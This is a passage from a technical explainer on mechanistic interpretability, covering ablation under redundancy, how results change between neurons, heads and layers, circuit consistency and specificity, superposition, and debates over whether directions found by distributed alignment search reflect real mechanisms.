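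The obvious remedy for redundancy is to ablate several components at once. In MambaVision, removing whole groups of blocks caused damage that removing single blocks had not. This works when a researcher already knows which components belong together. Otherwise, the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the size of the group. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the name movers and their backups form a group of eleven.

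Conditional ablation needs far fewer runs. The researcher removes a known set of components and measures how much the effect of each remaining component grows. The results differ by arrangement, as the last row of the table of arrangements shows. Once A is removed, the effect of removing B rises from 0 to 1 in the OR arrangement, falls from 1 to 0 in the AND arrangement, and stays the same in the ADDER. The effect of removing a component that does nothing stays at 0.

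Gong and colleagues tested this with the three name movers as the known set. Measuring the other 141 heads took 284 evaluations, two for each head and two shared. The method ranked a documented backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Measuring effects only after the removal scored 76%, because it also picks up heads that were already important before it. The result depended on removing the right heads, since the score fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing, when they removed other sets of three whose loss did similar damage.

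The main limitation is that the researcher has to supply the known set. If any one of three components is enough and the researcher removes only the first, conditional ablation finds neither of the other two, because each can compensate for the loss of the other. There is also less evidence that the method works on other mechanisms. Gong and colleagues compared its scores with directly measured repair in twelve further tests. The two agreed in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

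Chen and colleagues address this by combining noising and denoising in one search, which requires no known set and only about twice the work. Circuits from repeated searches then differed less from one another, as one would expect if the search no longer kept an arbitrary half of each OR pair. The circuits were no more faithful than those from noising alone, because one half of an OR pair is enough to reproduce the behaviour.

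A researcher can also delete a circuit after finding it, then search again for another that does the same job. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, and the second search found almost nothing in any of the four models tested. A compact backup is therefore unlikely, but there could still be one spread over many more edges, or one that only a different set of prompts would reveal.

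## How does the answer change between neurons, heads and layers?

Ablating an MLP layer means ablating all of its neurons together, so choosing a unit of analysis means choosing which parts to ablate as a group. Suppose 50 neurons in one layer of a 12-layer model contribute equally and additively to an effect. Ablating that layer removes the whole effect and ablating any other layer removes none of it, so the effect is fully localized by layer. Ablating one of the 50 neurons removes only 2%, so a researcher who ignores anything below 5% would find one important layer and no important neurons.

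The table adds two variations, using the size of GPT-2 small (3,072 neurons per layer). The last two columns give the smallest share of units that carries 80% of the effect.

| Where the effect sits | Layers above 5% | Neurons above 5% | Neurons above 1% | Share of layers | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 neurons in one layer | 1 | 0 | 50 | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| 50 neurons spread over all 12 layers | 12 | 0 | 50 | 83% | 0.11% |
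| All 3,072 neurons of one layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

When the 50 neurons are spread over the whole network, the effect measured by layer moves from one end of the scale to the other, but the values in the neuron columns stay the same.

The last row shows why shares at different granularities aren't comparable. The effect is spread evenly across the neurons in its layer, yet its share is 6.7% by neuron and 8.3% by layer. If layers are equal in size, all the neurons in a layer make up the same share of the network as the layer itself, and leaving out any that aren't needed lowers that share. Finer units can therefore never give a larger share, so a smaller percentage by neuron is not evidence of stronger localization.

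Selecting a fixed share of units can also mislead, because a share that suits layers can be far too large for neurons. Ten percent of 12 layers is about one layer, which is the right answer in the first row, but ten percent of the neurons is 3,686. A selection that includes all 50 neurons that matter would therefore include 3,636 that do nothing.

Lowering the threshold helps only if the measurements are precise. Suppose the threshold is 2% and each measured effect has random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. About 25 of the 50 neurons would pass, along with roughly 840 of the 36,814 that have no effect. The same error would hardly matter for a layer with an effect of 100%.

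### Single units in image classifiers

Researchers were already arguing about this in 2018. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in image classifiers to find out whether those that respond mainly to one class of image matter most. If m is a unit's average activation on its favourite class and n its average over all the others, then

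selectivity = (m − n) / (m + n)

A unit that is active on only one class has a selectivity of 1. The correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

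They set ablated units to zero because setting them to their average output did more damage, the opposite of the typical result for GPT-2 small. The units in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative, so zero was probably a normal value for many of them.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage is hard to see in average accuracy. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they zeroed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With so many classes, losing 23 points on one lowers the average by just 0.06 points. They also found that zeroing more selective units did less damage overall but more damage to the class most affected. The two studies are therefore compatible,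 and a unit's importance depends on how finely the researcher divides the behaviour as well as the network.

Zhou and colleagues then removed several units at a time, choosing those whose removal most reduced accuracy on one class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference. The damage therefore depends on which units are removed, although choosing units by the damage their removal causes guarantees some contrast with random ones.

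### Removing attention heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) ran similar tests on heads in an English-to-French translation model. They zeroed, one at a time, the 96 heads in the encoder, the part of the model that processes the English sentence. Only eight of these ablations significantly changed translation quality, and four of the eight improved it.

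"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" reduced one layer of a translation model at a time to its single best head. Most layers worked about as well with one head as with 16. The big exception was the last of the layers that connect the French output to the English input. Leaving it with one head lowered the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

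When Michel and colleagues removed heads from all layers together, starting with those that a gradient estimate ranked lowest, they could remove about 20% before performance dropped sharply. In BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the limit was about 40%. Most of the heads had to stay, even though hardly any had seemed necessary alone in the first test, and one head had seemed enough for nearly every layer in the second.

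### Are circuits consistent and specific?

Li and Subramani compared single MLP neurons with larger units, heads and whole MLP layers (called components below), on the same six tasks. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They tested five models, which were two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B.

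For each task, Li and Subramani scored every unit on 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% on each example as that example's circuit. A unit belongs to the task's circuit if it appears in at least half of the examples' circuits. They did this once with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and once with RelP, both of which are gradient-based methods.

A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples. Reuse measures this as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. A circuit is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than others. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit, minus its average loss from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits.

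Removing a tenth of a network does some harm whichever tenth it is. Li and Subramani therefore also ablated a capacity-matched random control, a random set of units from outside the circuit with the same number of each type, and defined

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

| | Components, integrated gradients | Components, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
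|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap with zeros (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap with means (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |
| Necessity with zeros | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity with means | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific. Using neurons as the unit instead gives specific circuits, but they are no longer consistent. This pattern held when ablation replaced activations with their averages over the task's corrupted prompts instead of with zeros.

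Part of the contrast probably comes from how much of the network each ablation removes. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and its circuits contain on average 23.7 of them for an addition problem and 20.0 for a hard ARC question. Two such circuits must share at least 17.7 layers on average, however different the tasks are, and zeroing 20 MLP layers would ruin almost any skill. By contrast, the model's neuron circuits contain on average about 2,200 of its 239,616 neurons, less than 1%.

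Other results are consistent with this. RelP's gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models (13.1 and 13.7 points), where its circuits contain at most half of the MLP layers. In the other three models, the circuits usually contain more than half, and the gap is between −1.0 and 1.1 points. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit became specific in most models. When they kept the top 30% of neurons instead of 10%, the neuron gaps shrank to 18.1 and 14.8 points.

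The random control has a similar problem. Judging by the published circuit sizes, every component circuit found with integrated gradients contains more than half of its model's MLP layers. Too few MLP layers remain outside the circuit to build a control with the same number, so the necessity of 0.56 is hard to interpret. RelP's circuits in Gemma 2 2B leave enough layers for a matching control, and their necessity was only 0.11.

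The neuron analysis also covers less of the model, because it leaves every attention head in place. The known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, which may be why ablating the neuron circuit for that task didn't reduce accuracy on it.

### Why do tasks share components?

Li and Subramani suggest that some MLP layers do work that every task needs, such as turning tokens into a useful form. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits: 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Another attended mostly to the prompt itself, and picked out the digits in addition problems and the names in indirect object prompts. That head seems to do a similar job in several tasks. If so, the circuits share it because of how the model works, not because the method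 failed.

A different explanation is that two tasks use different features in the same component. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, an arrangement known as superposition. Two neurons, for instance, can hold three features if these point in directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction. When feature B is active, the reading is 1/4 + 3/4 = 1. Zeroing the first neuron removes the 1/4, and zeroing the second removes the 3/4.

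| Neuron set to zero | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 0% | 75% | 75% |

A task that needs B and another that needs C would both depend heavily on the second neuron, even though they use different features. Ablating the two neurons as one component would remove all three features and make all three tasks look alike. Spreading a feature across many neurons makes each neuron look unimportant. If a feature's direction has the value 1/√50 in each of 50 neurons, zeroing one of them removes (1/√50)² = 2% of the reading, as in the opening example.

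Superposition does not seem to be the whole problem. If it were, using features as the units should give circuits that are both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani found that circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neuron circuits, with average gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of normal accuracy, but still much less consistent than component circuits. Reuse was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% for components. Most of the gain over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%.

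This is preliminary evidence from one model, and the autoencoders failed to explain between 6% and 53% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. The ablations left that unexplained part in place. The feature circuits were also about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits (226 features against 2,242 neurons), but this too depends on what the 10% is taken from. Li and Subramani took it from all 239,616 neurons, but only from the 10,700 to 31,100 features that differed between the clean and corrupted prompts.

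A circuit can have low reuse without being noisy. On indirect object identification, ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. If so, a single list of features for the whole task would leave out the ones that produce the answer.

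Some heads do seem specific to a task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) restored small sets of heads and compared the recovery with that from random sets of the same size. Two heads recovered 0.32 and 0.40 of the behaviour on two number-comparison tasks, which was 79.5 and 46.2 standard deviations above the random sets. On the ten other tasks, they did no better than random. These margins are so large mainly because random pairs of heads have almost no effect. Seven heads for indirect object identification recovered more of the behaviour, 0.67, but were only 3.6 standard deviations above the random sets.

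This result doesn't contradict Li and Subramani's, because these heads had already been singled out as task-specific. A circuit can contain a few specialized heads along with many MLP layers that every task needs. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) gives another example, heads whose output represents the task in words. On average, 73% of a task's heads of this kind were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples, but different types of task used different heads.

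### The same behaviour in different units

A study can also search several levels at once. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, trained switches for whole layers, heads and neurons together in GPT-2 small. A switched-off unit receives its activation from a corrupted prompt, and switching off a layer switches off everything inside it. The three tasks were indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a year so that a war ends after it starts. The circuits got 96% to 99% of the answers right. The table shows how much of the network each circuit kept.

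| Task | MLP layers | MLP neurons | Attention layers | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 50% | 26.4% | 50% | 23.6% |
| Pronouns | 25% | 8.9% | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Years | 50% | 9.1% | 41.7% | 6.2% |

The indirect object and year tasks are equally localized by MLP layer, with six layers each, but the year task needs only about a third as many neurons. The pronoun task uses ten of the 12 attention layers and the indirect object task only six, though both need a similar number of heads (32 and 34). No single ranking of the tasks by localization fits all four columns. The exact percentages depend on the training, because Haider and colleagues set a separate penalty for keeping units at each level.

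Circuits that keep the same share of units can also perform differently depending on the type of unit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) kept 70% of the units in Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect object task, once by component and once by neuron. Both circuits got a perfect score in a patching test. With everything outside them zeroed, the component circuit scored 0.35 and the neuron circuit 0.24, on a scale where the full model scores 1. This was a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

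Even the word "neuron" can refer to different units. Some studies use each neuron's activation as the unit, and others use each coordinate of the output vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. For the same layers and task, circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output coordinates.

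The paper proposes that features tend to line up with individual neurons because the network applies a nonlinear function to each activation separately. Nothing similar encourages features to line up with the output coordinates. With RelP, about 200 activations were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. This can be consistent with a reuse of 3.9%, because the tasks were narrow sentence templates and the search ranked neurons by their average score over 300 pairs of prompts. A small set can work well on average even if the top neurons vary a lot between examples.

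### Two methods, two circuits

Even when the unit of analysis stays the same, the circuit can change with the attribution method. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the component circuits from their two attribution methods overlapped by only 0.23. With integrated gradients alone, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For circuits of equal size, these overlaps correspond to sharing 37% and 72% of components.

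Settings within one method can matter just as much. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) searched for circuits for the year task in a Llama model. Changing both the replacement value and the way scores were combined, from their sum to their median, produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086.

Some of the variation comes from pooling prompts that the model handles differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect object prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that prompts with two people and prompts with three also formed separate groups in GPT-2. Even if each group had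 its own consistent circuit, reuse measured over all the prompts would still be low.

A low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits work differently. Makou and colleagues found that different circuits for a copying task were interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, the circuits differed in both structure and function. Testing whether the circuits from integrated gradients and RelP are interchangeable would help show whether their overlap of 0.23 reflects two mechanisms or two partial descriptions of one.

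## Can a single direction seem to carry a behaviour that it does not carry?

Neurons, heads and layers may all be the wrong unit if networks represent features as directions that run across many neurons. Ideally, patching one direction would change one feature without affecting others that share the same neurons. A researcher can patch the 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 small MLP layer one by one, but the layer has infinitely many directions, so the researcher has to search for the right one. If the search selects a direction only by its effect on the output, it can return one that the network doesn't use.

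### Removing or swapping one direction

Let h be an activation and v a vector of length 1. The dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v. Directional ablation removes that part:

h_new = h − (v·h)v

To swap it, a researcher takes a second activation h′ from another prompt and copies its value along v:

h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

This is subspace patching with a single direction. Everything at right angles to v stays the same. For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v·h = 2.6, and removing the part of h along v leaves (1.44, −1.08). If h′ = (1, 2), then v·h′ = 2.2, and replacing that part with the matching part of h′ gives (2.76, 0.68). With v = (1, 0), the two formulas reduce to zeroing and patching the first neuron.

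Directional ablation is the same as a swap with h′ = 0, so it shares the weakness of zero ablation. Replacing v·h with its average over a reference distribution gives the directional version of mean ablation.

### How distributed alignment search learns a direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. A researcher first proposes a variable that the network might compute, such as whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. For each pair of prompts, the researcher works out how the network should answer one prompt if the variable took its value from the other. DAS then swaps in the other prompt's activation along a trial direction, measures the probability p of that answer, and adjusts the direction to lower the average of −log p.

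Boundless DAS, one of the methods that Grant and colleagues tested, works similarly but swaps several dimensions at once. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer after the swap.

The loss depends only on the answer. It contains nothing about whether the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

### An output from two unrelated neurons

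*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a swap can succeed along a direction that plays no part in the behaviour. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every real input. The output equals the second neuron's value, so it is always 0 and the concept has no influence on it.

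Swapping the component along v = (1, 1)/√2 from the activation (+1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The components along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the swap adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to (−1, 0).

| What the researcher swaps | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First neuron | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
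| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The output changes only when the swap mixes the two neurons. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. The activation along the diagonal direction differs between the prompts because of the first neuron and affects the output because of the second. The network never produces the patched activation on its own, so this is a case of what Grant and colleagues call pernicious divergence.

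The direction doesn't have to be exactly diagonal. If it lies at an angle α from the first neuron's axis, the output after the swap is 2 cos α sin α = sin 2α. This is already 0.34 at 10 degrees and peaks at 45 degrees, so training that rewards a larger effect would push the direction towards 45 degrees.

Makelov and colleagues expect real MLP layers to contain such pairs of directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer turns 3,072 neuron activations into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on later computation. If a feature travels through the residual stream from one component to another, the MLP layers in between receive it, and some of their disconnected dimensions will probably correlate with it. The same layers can also write in almost any direction of the stream, including the one that carries the feature, even if they normally don't.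 An MLP layer that only sits between the two components could therefore look like part of the mechanism.

### Names and facts

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect object task. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) signal which position holds the repeated name, and name mover heads in later layers read that signal. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction carrying the position signal in that MLP's neurons, and another in the residual stream just after the layer, both at the last token.

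The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value. At 100% the model no longer prefers the right name, and above 100% it tends to prefer the wrong one. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that didn't occur in training.

| What the researcher swaps | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
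| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the two-neuron example. Swapping the whole activation slightly increases the model's preference for the right answer, while swapping one direction within it removes almost half of that preference. Most of that effect disappears when the direction's disconnected part, which no later layer can read, is removed. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part makes little difference. The comparison isn't exact, because no part of the stream is disconnected from every later component, so Makelov and colleagues had to define "disconnected"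 there as whatever the three name movers' queries can't read.

The last row adds independent support for the direction in the stream. Makelov and colleagues calculated which change to the stream most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. This gradient direction, found without training on the swap, had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the learned direction, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

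A control with random weights is the strongest evidence against the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a direction in a randomly initialized MLP. They swapped activations along that direction and added the resulting change in the MLP's output to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference more than swapping along the direction found in the real MLP did. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect must come mainly from the layer's position in the network.

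The conference version of the paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. In many layers, one learned direction was enough to make the model give the other landmark's city. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated the effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

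This also suggests how ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, can rewrite a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as applying the directional ablation formula with a vector v whose length need not be 1. When they removed the disconnected part of v, this substitute for the edit raised the false answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway, which would explain Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing doesn't predict where edits succeed.

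### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, inputs naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, and a direction that includes some of this variation reflects the network's geometry. They would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion."

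Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion can reject a correct explanation. Makelov and colleagues had used the example of a network that copies its input x. Its three neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. They regard the third neuron as the true carrier of x and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as illusory. Wu and colleagues split the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Replacing the third neuron's value for an input of 1 with its value for an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that using only the connected part gives an output of 1.8, so the supposedly true direction loses 80% of its effect.

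But that calculation uses a vector of length 0.45 in a formula that needs length 1. After rescaling, which Makelov and colleagues do in their code, the connected part gives an output of 5 and nothing is lost. The reply's claim that rescaling would make the loss larger is wrong. The objection still holds in another form, because the connected part of the illusory direction points the same way. It therefore also passes after rescaling, and the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network. The test does tell such directions apart in GPT-2 small, because the connected part can point in many different ways there.

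Wu and colleagues make two further criticisms of the experiments. First, the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers. They consider this a failure to find anything, because their own work with DAS routinely scores far higher, around 85% in one study of the model Alpaca. Second, they argue that a large relative fall in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

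That example isn't typical of this task, where the average logit difference was about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.5 logits. Makelov and colleagues also point out that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so we shouldn't expect one component to change the answer alone. In the reply, Wu and colleagues trained DAS on the heads of layer 8 one at a time. Every head scored 0%, although the layer's whole attention output scored about 48%. They conclude that the heads carry the information jointly. If so, a score of 4.2% doesn't show that a component contributes nothing.

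Their criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return one particular answer, and it would probably fail on any other fact. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about DAS used properly, but it supports the warning that success on a single pair is easy to achieve.

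The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. Wu and colleagues repeated the main measurements and got similar scores, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups also accept that the copying network has more than one valid description. In rotated coordinates, the "illusory" direction is the one that carries x.

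They still dispute how to describe a layer like the MLP of layer 8. It may play no part in the task, or it may contain two directions that both carry the position signal and cancel exactly. Swapping the whole activation can't distinguish between these possibilities. Makelov and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely because, by their argument, such a pair should appear in every MLP layer along the route, and because one appears even with random weights. The question matters for claims about where the network processes names, but not for someone who only wants to control the output.

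We also don't know how often trained directions use dormant pathways in practice. When Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in language models, DAS used them heavily. On the pronoun task, when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on that pathway. In GPT-2, penalizing abnormal activations in later layers cut the share from nearly all to under 5%. Liu and Chen found low rates in most unmodified models, but they measured them by intervening on the residual stream, so the rates are weak evidence about directions among MLP neurons.

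### How can a part do more than the whole?

Tigges and colleagues trained a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B. Swapping it at every position of one layer recovered 109.8% of the logit difference, which, taken literally, means that the direction contributed more than the whole state it is part of. Swapping the whole state at those positions recovers exactly 100%, because every route from the prompt to the answer passes through that layer.

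In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. Let Δ = h′ − h be the difference between the two activations, and w the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. To first order, as in attribution patching, the effects are

whole state: w·Δ

direction v: (w·v)(v·Δ)

If a researcher splits the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of the whole state. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. In the two-neuron example, Δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 1), so the two diagonals have effects of 1 and −1, which add up to 0.

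The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the whole state has an effect. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole state moves the output by 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w moves it by 1.207, and the direction at right angles to that one moves it by −0.207. The second effect is negative because the halfway direction shifts the second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts, and the other direction shifts it back. It doesn't come from a separate mechanism working against the answer.

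If all pairs of prompts share the same w up to scale, and θ is the angle between w and the average change in the state (weighted by that scale), then

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio of the halfway direction's effect to the whole state's effect is 1 at 0 degrees, 1.5 at 60 and 3.4 at 80. At 90 degrees, the whole state has no effect but the halfway direction still does. Makelov and colleagues described this form of the illusion.

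### What training rewards

The loss in standard DAS keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, even beyond the probability the network gives it on the real second prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore predicted that DAS would select directions near the top of the possible range. They tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks drawn from a pool of 90. They intervened on the final layer's output at the last token, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole prompt.

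Standard DAS had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, keeping the same initial directions. A squared-error objective with the whole state's effect on each pair as its target typically produced an effect within 3.0% of that target. An objective that matched the second prompt's next-token probabilities produced median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 times that of the whole state.

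These results are good evidence that the objective causes most of the excess, because the models, tasks and starting points didn't change. The geometry also predicted the size of the excess. On tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees. Before any training, the angle predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% per model. This check left out Gemma-2-9B, which limits its logits with an extra nonlinear step.

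The 109.8% score itself is weaker evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained the sentiment direction from three starting points and got an average of 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The score was not reliably above 100% in any of the seven models they tried. Tigges and colleagues had trained the direction only at the adjective but computed the score by swapping it at every position, so training never optimized the intervention that produced the score.

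In the middle layers of a network, a learned direction can seem to carry a behaviour at a position where the whole state has almost no influence. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on a review containing the words "I cherished it". Swapping the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 had 9% of the effect on the verdict that changing the whole review had, while intervening along the learned direction had 86%. When they held later attention weights at their normal values, the direction's effect also fell to 9%. The direction had worked mostly by making later heads attend more to that word.

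Across six small models, standard DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. A map of where DAS succeeds would include these sites in the mechanism. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the prompt. Training with the squared-error objective to match the effect of changing the whole prompt again produced larger effects than whole-state patching at most sites, but training to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same site produced effects close to it.

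The excess also affects how methods rank. On the benchmark CausalGym, DAS had scored about two to three times as high as whole-state patching, but the benchmark's code mixed up token positions on 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten tasks without this error, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods beat it in 76 of 600. DAS therefore ranks higher partly because it is the method that trains on the size of the effect.

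### When is the evidence sound?

Whole-state patching is a useful reference because it involves no training and transfers everything the network computed at that site. If patching the whole state has a clear effect and patching the direction has a similar or smaller one, the network could have produced the direction's effect. If the direction has a larger effect, the excess reflects the objective used to train the direction more than the network's own computation. If only the direction has an effect, that effect is not evidence that the network uses the site.

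Swapping the whole state at a single position is an imperfect reference, because the state may seem unimportant when it needs to change together with another position. Tanyel and Ayvaz allowed for this by also swapping each site together with one other part of the sentence, but the results hardly changed. The reference also fails when two prompts differ in more than the concept. In the benchmark RAVEL, for example, a method must change one attribute of an entity and keep the others, but swapping the whole state changes them all.

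A direction can also match the whole state's effect and still be the wrong one. In the copying network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory changes the output exactly as much as the whole state does. Their direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% to 123.6%, but this doesn't make it wrong. The gradient direction was similar to it, and that similarity is better evidence of whether the direction is right than the size of its effect.

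Directions found without optimizing the effect are easier to interpret. A common choice is the difference between the average activations for two classes of prompt. In the two-neuron example, this gives the first neuron's direction, and swapping along it correctly shows no effect. In the six small models, the difference of averages had 0.88 times the effect of the whole state, summed over sites, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the effect without any training. A researcher who avoids gradient descent can therefore still be misled by picking the direction with the largest effect.

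Held-out tests are necessary but can't rule out either problem. They can expose a direction that works only for the pair of facts or the few names in its training data, but not a dormant pathway that works for every prompt. The MLP direction in GPT-2 small, for example, passed with new names and a new template. The excess also persisted on new templates, where standard DAS exceeded the whole state in all 13 cases on the indirect object task with two names.

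Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm. Roughly, such a map can relabel the network's activations so that every swap lands on an activation that already produces the required answer. A perfect score is then no evidence of how the network works. Restricting the search to straight directions, by making the map linear, removes most of this freedom. But they found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, and suggested that the map may have learned the task itself.

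## How should a claim of localization be tested?

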